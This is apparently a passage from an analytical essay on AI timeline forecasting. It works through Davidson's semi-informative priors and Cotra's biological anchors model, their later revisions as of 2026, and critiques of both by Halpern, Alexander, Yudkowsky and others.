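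The adjustment mostly lowers high estimates. With equal initial weight on yearly first-trial probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 9.5% with fixed weights and 5.4% with adjusted ones. A more optimistic starting assumption can even lead to a lower final estimate. Someone who starts with a 20% chance that AGI is impossible, and otherwise a first-trial probability of 1/10, should have raised that 20% to 67% by 2020. Their estimate for 2036 would be 5.9%, lower than if they had started at 1/100.

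| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability for a calendar year | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Date from which failures count | 1956 | 85% on 1956, 15% on a late start | 20% on 1956, 80% on a late start |
| Initial weight on calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Initial weight on researcher-years | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Initial weight on computation | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Initial weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
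| **Chance of AGI by 2036** | **1%** | **8%** | **18%** |
| **Chance of AGI by 2100** | **5%** | **20%** | **35%** |

Davidson calls the low and high estimates quite extreme, because each combines several cautious or several bold choices. The figures for 2100 also depend on forecasts far beyond the data. The central estimate assumes that the number of AI researchers grows by 11% a year until 2036 and by about 4% afterwards, and that spending on the largest training run stops rising at $1 billion. It gives a 20% chance that someone builds AGI this century. Raising that to two-thirds, Karnofsky's figure for the related milestone of transformative AI, needs evidence that is eight times as likely if AGI arrives this century as if it doesn't.

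The summary table makes it hard to tell which assumptions matter most. Hanson (2020), in *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, contrasts ideal mathematical papers, which state their assumptions and conclusions at the start, with papers whose readers have to dig because "key assumptions are scattered throughout". In the central estimate, for example, half of the 30% weight on computation goes to a version that combines the evolution figure with a late start, but readers learn this only from a late section and an appendix. After the adjustment for past failure, this version supplies almost two-fifths of the final 8%. If the whole 30% went to the version that uses no biology, the estimate would be about 6%. That change is modest, so the conclusion still holds, but it is less of an outside view than it appears.

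### Whether the method makes any wild event likely

One objection is that the same method would make any wild event look likely. With the AGI inputs and yearly trials from 1956, the chance of finding the philosopher's stone by 2036 would also be 4.2%, which is absurd. Davidson replies that such events call for different inputs. No serious scientific field is looking for the stone, people have failed to find it for many centuries, it is probably impossible, and few resources go into the search.

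These changes differ greatly in their effect. If people have looked for the stone for 2,000 years, counting all those failures lowers the chance of finding it in the next sixteen years to 0.7%, or about 1 in 145, which is still far too high. Then putting an initial weight of 99% on the stone being impossible lowers the chance further, to about 1 in 110,000. So the reply works, but mainly because of a judgement about what is possible, which the framework takes as an input.

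A sceptic could treat AGI the same way. An initial weight of 99% on AGI being impossible gives it a chance of about 1 in 2,900 by 2036. The sceptic would have to explain why machines can't do what human brains do, which is much harder than arguing against alchemy. But this argument is about AGI itself and gets no support from the formula.

Most of the other inputs that separate AGI from the stone also rest on judgement. Davidson picks the first-trial probability by interpreting a few loosely related reference classes, and he says he weighted the versions by intuition. The start date depends partly on the historical record and partly on which early efforts one decides to count. Only the resources going into a project can be measured directly, and even there he uses papers as a proxy for researchers.

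For some events, he recommends forecasting the first clear warning signs instead. Nobody needs a prior on whether people will have colonised Mars within a few years, because a colony would require long, visible preparation. People disagree about whether AGI would also give clear warning, so this advice is less useful for AGI.

Judgements this rough may also fail to distinguish between milestones. Davidson asks whether he would have given similar forecasts for a chess grandmaster program or for superintelligence, and admits that his inputs might not respond to small changes in the definition of AGI. In 2021, a first-trial probability of 1/50 would have implied only about a 4% chance that AI could pass for a person in a text conversation by 2025. Language models have since reached that milestone, at least in short conversations. This is some evidence that the method gives too low a probability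 to milestones that AI research is about to reach, though one case can't refute a 4% forecast.

### Halpern's objection to a single probability

Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist at Cornell University who reviewed the report, thought that the central estimate he was shown, around 7%, was as reasonable as any other single figure, but he objected to giving a single estimate at all. Someone who knows that a coin is fair and someone who knows nothing about its bias will both give heads a probability of one half, although the first is much more confident in that number. Davidson's weighted average does not show this difference in confidence. Halpern also suspected that the report had left out considerations that nobody had thought of. As examples of what could change the chance of success, he said that a government might turn against AI research or a country might attack a rival that seemed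 close to AGI.

Halpern would keep a set of probability distributions, each with a weight, and choose the action with the smallest weighted regret. Regret is the amount by which an action falls short of the best available one. Davidson answered that he had wanted to begin with the simplest version of the analysis, and that comparing decision rules would require him to specify the possible actions and their payoffs. He illustrated the difference with a choice about investing in AI safety research:

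| | AGI is near | AGI is far away |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | 3 | 0 |
| Don't invest | 1 | 1 |

Suppose there are five equally weighted views, one certain that AGI is near and four certain that it is far. Investing has an expected payoff of 3/5 and not investing has a payoff of 1, so someone who maximises expected payoff doesn't invest. But investing causes a regret of at most 1, whereas not investing causes a regret of 2 if AGI is near, so someone who follows Halpern's rule invests.

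The example shows that a low probability of AGI doesn't settle what to do about it. However, the result under Halpern's rule depends heavily on which views are chosen. In this example, a single view decides the matter as long as it has more than half the weight of each of the others, however many there are. Judging which views deserve that much weight leads to much the same disagreement that people have about priors.

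### The estimate at the end of 2026

Six more years without AGI in Davidson's sense, from 2021 to 2026, have lowered the calendar-year estimate of its chance by 2036 from 16/379 to 10/379, or 2.6%. The estimate for 2040 is 14/383, or 3.7%. The researcher-year estimates, with growth still at 11% a year, are about 5% by 2036 and 7% by 2040.

Davidson calculated in advance that his central estimate for 2036 would fall from 8% to 4.6% if nobody had built AGI by 2025. Most of that fall comes from having fewer years left before 2036. When each trial is a calendar year, a year without AGI moves one trial from the future to the past, and the denominator stays at 379.

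Some current forecasts are much higher. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, the researcher Ege Erdil gave 2040 as his median date for full automation. Full automation is related to AGI but not identical, since it might also require robots and time for businesses to adopt them. Moving from 3.7% to even odds takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 26 to 1, or about 14 to 1 when starting from the researcher-year version. That is strong evidence for a trend line to provide, but far weaker than the smallest priors would require.

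The computation used in the largest training runs has grown much faster than Davidson expected. His central forecast was a $1 billion training run by 2036, with computation 100 times cheaper than in 2020. Such a run would use roughly 6.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about 4.3 orders of magnitude more than GPT-3. The research group Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. So in the first five years, the largest runs covered about three-quarters of the rise he forecast over sixteen years, measured in orders of magnitude.

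In his model, past growth in computation slightly lowers the estimated chance of AGI because it adds failed trials, and only further growth raises it. Each tenfold rise counts as about 231 trials, so the 3.2 orders of magnitude between GPT-3 and Grok 4 add roughly 740 failures. If growth slows and the largest run in 2036 only matches his forecast, the version without biology gives about a 2% chance of AGI between Grok 4 and 2036. If computation instead rises by another four orders of magnitude, it gives about 8%.

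Someone who looked at what the extra computation had produced would probably reason differently. The person in isolation doesn't know that AI systems now write software and prove new theorems, and would update the same way if GPT-3's successors had been no better than GPT-3. Davidson also leaves out surveys of AI researchers and any estimate of how far the field has come. In 2021 he thought the gap between AI systems and people, for example in scientific research and writing novels, should lower the chance of AGI in the next few years. That gap has since narrowed a great deal, so this reason for going below the prior is now weaker.

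Davidson's later work uses more of the evidence that his semi-informative priors report excludes. In a 2023 report on takeoff speeds, he modelled how AI might automate the economy and AI research. He gave even odds that less than three years would pass between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. In 2025 he and Daniel Eth argued that once AI systems can do AI research, software might improve faster and faster even without more computer chips.

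If that is right, the outside-view estimate also changes, because AI systems that do research could count as researchers. Suppose total research effort doubled every year from 2027 to 2036. Those ten doublings would count as about 165 typical years, and the researcher-year version would give a 26% chance of AGI by 2036 instead of 5%. The assumption that AI labour is as useful as human labour would then matter more than the choice of prior.

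## Cotra's estimate from the computation of brains and evolution

The isolated person in Davidson's thought experiment knows how fast computing power is growing, but not how much of it AGI would need. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) tries to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative model, meaning a single AI system whose many copies would together amount to transformative AI. She then estimates when a developer could afford that much computation. Her result is therefore a second argument about when transformative AI will arrive, not a prior in Davidson's sense, though part of Davidson's own computation estimate uses the same biological figures.

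Cotra's model starts with the computation needed to train a transformative AI system using 2020 methods. Better algorithms reduce that requirement each year, while cheaper hardware and bigger budgets increase the computation a developer can buy. Transformative AI becomes affordable when developers can buy as much computation as training requires. The starting requirement is the hardest part to estimate, because nobody has trained such a system. Cotra treats the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and looks for biological quantities, or anchors, that might indicate how much computation is needed to produce it.

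### The six anchors

The lifetime anchor is the simplest. If a brain performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and takes about 10⁹ seconds (32 years) to reach peak productivity, it performs 10²⁴ FLOP in that time. That is only about ten times what DeepMind used to train AlphaStar, its StarCraft-playing system. But machines learn less efficiently than people. GPT-3, for example, processed about a hundred lifetimes' worth of reading. Cotra therefore raises the median a thousandfold, to 10²⁷ FLOP.

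She then adjusts for the absence of transformative systems at the time, since some well-funded company would probably have built one already if training at AlphaStar's scale or slightly above were enough. She rules out requirements below 10²³ FLOP and discounts those between 10²³ and 10²⁷. This removes about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and moves its median to about 10²⁸ FLOP.

The evolution anchor counts the computation in all animal brains since the first neurons, roughly 10¹⁶ seconds ago. Cotra assumes that the average ancestor was about as complex as a nematode worm, performing 10⁴ FLOP per second, and that 10²¹ of them were alive at any time. Multiplying the three numbers gives 10⁴¹ FLOP. Researchers could probably beat evolution by using smaller populations and clearer tests of fitness, but she doesn't lower the median, partly because the estimate omits things such as the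 precursors of neurons.

The three neural network anchors use a formula for the cost of training:

$$\text{training FLOP} = F \times H \times K P^{\alpha}$$

*F* is the computation the model performs per "subjective second", the time it takes to process as much as a person does in a second. Cotra's central value is 10¹⁶, ten times her figure for the brain. *P* is the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. She puts it at about 3 × 10¹⁴, assuming the same ratio of computation to parameters as in existing networks. $KP^{\alpha}$ is the number of pieces of experience that training needs, where *K* is about 1,700 and α is about 0.8.

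*H*, the effective horizon length, is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. Cotra calls it her biggest source of uncertainty. A supervisor can judge a customer-service reply within seconds or minutes. An automated scientist, however, would have to learn unfamiliar skills about as efficiently as people do. Evolution selected for that ability over generations lasting months or years, and it might take a similar time to tell which of two models learns better. But human feedback could reward promising steps early, and skills learned on short tasks might carry over to long ones. Cotra therefore uses short, medium and long horizons, centred on 32 seconds, nine hours and one year.

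The genome anchor keeps the brain-sized computation and the long horizon but limits the model to about 750 million parameters, the number of bytes in the human genome. Its rationale is that evolution searched among compact genomes rather than all possible brains. Cotra tests this idea by estimating what it would have cost in 2020 to train a model to learn new video games as quickly as a person does. Her neural network assumptions give about $200 million, so it was unsurprising that nobody had done it. With a genome's worth of parameters, it would have cost only two or three million dollars, so researchers' failure to do it counts against the anchor.

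| Anchor | Median requirement with 2020 methods (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any anchor implies | no estimate | 10% |

Cotra chooses the weights by judgement. She gives an 80% chance that the long-horizon amount of computation or less would be enough, and 90% for the evolution amount or less, then sets the other weights by how plausible she finds each anchor. The last 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is too low, in which case the model assumes no transformative AI this century. She thinks someone could defend reserving 25% for this possibility, but not 50% or more. One of her reasons is that AlphaStar's training used less computation than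 animal brains performed in a single second of evolution. If machine learning were no more efficient than evolution, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the earliest jellyfish-like animals.

### From a requirement to a date

Epoch AI's 2022 summary of the model describes the trends used to convert these requirements into dates. Better algorithms halve the requirement every two to three years, up to a limit that depends on the anchor. The price of computation halves every 2.5 years until it has fallen a millionfold. After 2025, spending on the largest training run doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the largest economy.

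The medium-horizon anchor, which has the most weight, has a median requirement of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP across Cotra's full ranges. (Multiplying the central inputs gives about 2 × 10³⁵.) If the requirement halves every 2.5 years, it falls to 7.5 × 10³³ by 2025. Cotra assumed that a dollar bought 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020, and it buys four times as much in 2025. A developer willing to spend $1 billion on one run in 2025 would therefore get 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The requirement is about 19 million times larger, a gap of 24 doublings. The three trends together supply 1.3 doublings a year, so the gap closes in about nineteen years, around 2044.

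Combining all the anchors gives about an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median is 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050. She also published a conservative version and an aggressive one, with medians of 2090 and 2040. She thought the model probably overstated the chance of early arrival, because regulation or other bottlenecks could delay it, and understated the chance of later arrival, because researchers might find a route other than scaling up 2020 methods.

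### Cotra's revisions

Two years later, Cotra (2022) moved her median to about 2040 in *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*. Her probability of transformative AI by 2036 rose from 15% to 35%, which corresponds to evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 3 to 1. Her probability by 2050 rose only from 50% to 60%.

Cotra shortened her timeline mainly because she lowered the bar for transformative AI. In 2020 she had pictured a system that could do nearly everything a remote worker can, especially scientific research. She now thought it would be enough to automate most of the work of AI research, since the resulting systems could soon automate the rest. Such a system might not need to learn new skills as efficiently as a person, which made short-horizon training more plausible. She also gave weight to a new anchor, the compute needed to scale up a language model to roughly the size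 of a brain.

Other changes came more from new evidence. Deep learning had kept improving with scale, on some benchmarks faster than forecasters expected. Cotra also found that a dollar bought nearly ten times as much computation in 2020 as she had assumed. Other evidence favored a later date. Companies had been slower than she expected to turn language models into useful products, and newer research suggested that a model of a given size needs more training data than she had assumed.

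Cotra acknowledged pressures on her judgement in both directions. A large revision would make her earlier report look less reasonable, which gave her a reason to revise too little. But most of her friends and colleagues expected AI soon, and over those two years almost everyone who criticised her dates told her they were too late. A ratio of 3 to 1 that comes largely from rethinking a definition is weaker support than the same ratio from an experiment.

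More recently, Cotra has given a median of 2031 or 2032 for a milestone weaker than transformative AI. The 2020 model gave about a 10% chance of transformative AI itself by those years.

AI progress has also outpaced her short-range forecasts. In January 2026, her median forecast was that by the end of the year AI would succeed about half the time on software tasks that take a human expert 24 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Cotra, 2026) reports that by March the research group METR, where she now works, had estimated this task length at about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a range from 5 to 66. She raised her guess for December to more than 100 hours. She kept a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research during 2026 and thought it much more likely within three to five years.

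In August, Cotra (2026) checked ten broader predictions in *Hurtling through 2026*. AI systems had finished a Pokémon game and earned perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but were nowhere near being able to organise a wedding for 100 guests. Milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than she had predicted. She didn't think this should automatically raise her probability of more extreme outcomes, and noted that she had picked tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI.

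### Which inputs were wrong

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander (2026) compared the model's assumptions with what happened, relying on a 2025 review by John Crox that used Epoch AI's data. Cotra was close on the growth in spending and the fall in hardware prices. She didn't account for training runs getting longer, so she underestimated the growth in computation. Her largest error was expecting algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, when they became about 200% more efficient each year.

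| Input | Cotra's assumption | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3 times better each year | 3 times better each year |
| Computation per dollar in 2020 | 10¹⁷ FLOP | nearly 10 times more |
| Length of training runs | left out | increasing |
| Growth in spending and fall in prices | as above | close to the assumption |

Over five years, the difference in algorithms alone is a factor of about 60. Cotra had warned that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends", and her estimate came mainly from the ImageNet study that Davidson also used. She lengthened that study's halving time from 16 months to between two and three years, because researchers can aim directly at a narrow benchmark but not at transformative AI. This adjustment accounts for a little under a third of the error. Most of the rest came from the study's use of a task that had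 become easy, and later research found much faster gains on tasks at the frontier.

Alexander puts the growth in effective computation, which combines hardware and algorithms, at a factor of 10.7 a year, compared with 3.6 in the forecasts. Cotra's assumptions for the years after 2025 together imply growth of only about 2.5 times a year, so the gap is larger for those years.

These corrections make the date in the worked example much earlier. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year and nothing else changes, the medium-horizon requirement becomes affordable around 2032 instead of 2044. If the calculation also starts from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and uses the full 10.7, the date is about 2030. Crox also got 2030 when he put the new numbers into Davidson's 2023 model, which builds on Cotra's. Both calculations assume that algorithms keep improving at this rate until 2030, which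 would make them nearly sixty thousand times as efficient as in 2020.

*Contra Alexander's half defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply to Alexander, objects that estimating the computation AGI requires is the hard part, and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. Nobody can yet say how wrong, since no one has built a transformative system. The evidence so far counts against the lowest anchor. If training methods have become three times more efficient each year, matching Grok 4's training with 2020 methods would take about 10²⁹ FLOP. That is ten times the lifetime anchor's median, and Grok 4 didn't transform the world. On the same trends, the largest runs will reach the short-horizon median in 2027. If transformative AI arrives around then, the medium-horizon anchor will have overestimated the requirement by a factor of about 1,000.

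Alexander thinks the short-horizon anchor is already ruled out, because AI can do tasks that take people seconds or even hours and still isn't AGI. He seems to confuse two kinds of horizon. METR measures the length of tasks a finished system can complete, while Cotra's horizon concerns the feedback used in training. Systems that learned largely by predicting the next word can now do tasks that take people hours, which suggests that short-horizon training carries over to longer tasks better than Cotra feared.

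The blogger Nostalgebraist had pointed out early on that the weak input, the forecast for algorithms, came from one paper about image classifiers. Marius Hobbhahn, in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, reran the model with other inputs and found 2025 to 2040 the most likely period for transformative AI. He also objected that Cotra had used single values instead of ranges for the trends in prices and algorithms. Ranges would have put more probability on early dates, and would probably have shown how much the result depended on the algorithms.

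### Whether the biology does any work

Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach in a 2021 essay. He argued that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that we can't infer how much one needs from how much the other uses. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict AGI for the year when computers could draw 20 watts. He also expected researchers to find new methods that a steady trend in algorithmic efficiency couldn't represent, and so expected AI sooner than Cotra did.

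Alexander replies that no such break has occurred and that progress has mostly followed measurable trends. But he grants that Yudkowsky was right that Cotra's forecast was too late. Yudkowsky had reasoned that if existing methods were going to take until the 2050s, someone would probably find better ones first. Existing methods then improved faster than Cotra forecast. The dispute still matters to Yudkowsky because of the report's influence. *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (Yudkowsky 2025) argues that Open Philanthropy's timelines centred on Cotra's thirty-year median as late as 2020, and that such bad estimates controlled funding.

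One can test how much the biology contributes by removing most of it. If the requirement is equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude between the lifetime median of 10²⁸ and the evolution median of 10⁴¹, with the same 10% held back, the trends in the worked example give a median date in the mid-to-late 2040s, not far from Cotra's 2052. The detailed reasoning about genomes and horizons therefore has little effect on the median, which depends mainly on the two endpoints and the speed of the trends. This supports Yudkowsky's suspicion of the anchors, but it also means that discrediting any one of them would hardly change the median date.

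David Schneider-Joseph found a more specific weakness, which Alexander passed on in *Open Thread 422*. To judge how far machine learning falls short of the brain, Cotra compared other technologies with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Those comparisons would have given almost the same answer in 2000 or 2040, but the model needs an estimate specific to the algorithms of 2020. A forecaster who had used them in 2000, and then halved the compute requirement every 2.5 years, would have reached a figure for 2020 about 250 times lower than Cotra's. On her trends, that brings the date of transformative AI forward by about six years.

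Cotra's way of combining the anchors is also open to question. Her weighted average treats them as rival estimates of the least computation that would be enough. If the anchors are instead rough measurements of the same quantity, their distributions should be multiplied, which would make very early or very late arrival less likely. If they describe separate routes that could each succeed, the date depends on the successful route that needs the least computation. Cotra partly allows for this by asking whether each amount of computation, or a smaller one, would work. Alexander thinks the weighting matters little for the median, since the highest and lowest anchors cancel out and the medium-horizon anchor alone gives nearly the same result. He couldn't tell whether this was due to good method or luck.

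Karnofsky concedes most of the specific weaknesses and defends a more modest use of the model. He argues in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that it can limit the plausible dates without identifying the right one. Training one enormous model is a brute-force approach, so the date when it becomes affordable is a soft upper limit, and a cleverer method could arrive sooner. On this reading, progress faster than the 2052 median implies doesn't refute the model. But this defence makes the model harder to test, and many readers took 2050 as a forecast.

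The upper limit also depends on the trends lasting for decades. Nostalgebraist argued that the model's conclusion is mostly a restatement of its assumption that computation will keep getting cheaper. Alexander thinks this hardly matters now, because AGI seems likely to arrive before the trend ends. It matters more to anyone who doubts that and wants to know whether brute force would eventually work. After the millionfold fall in prices that Cotra allows, $1 trillion buys 10³⁵ FLOP. Reaching the evolution anchor would also take a millionfold improvement in algorithms. If prices and the computation required each halve every 2.5 years, both gains take until about 2070. A sceptic who expects either trend to stop well before then can accept all six anchors and still reject the 78% for 2100.
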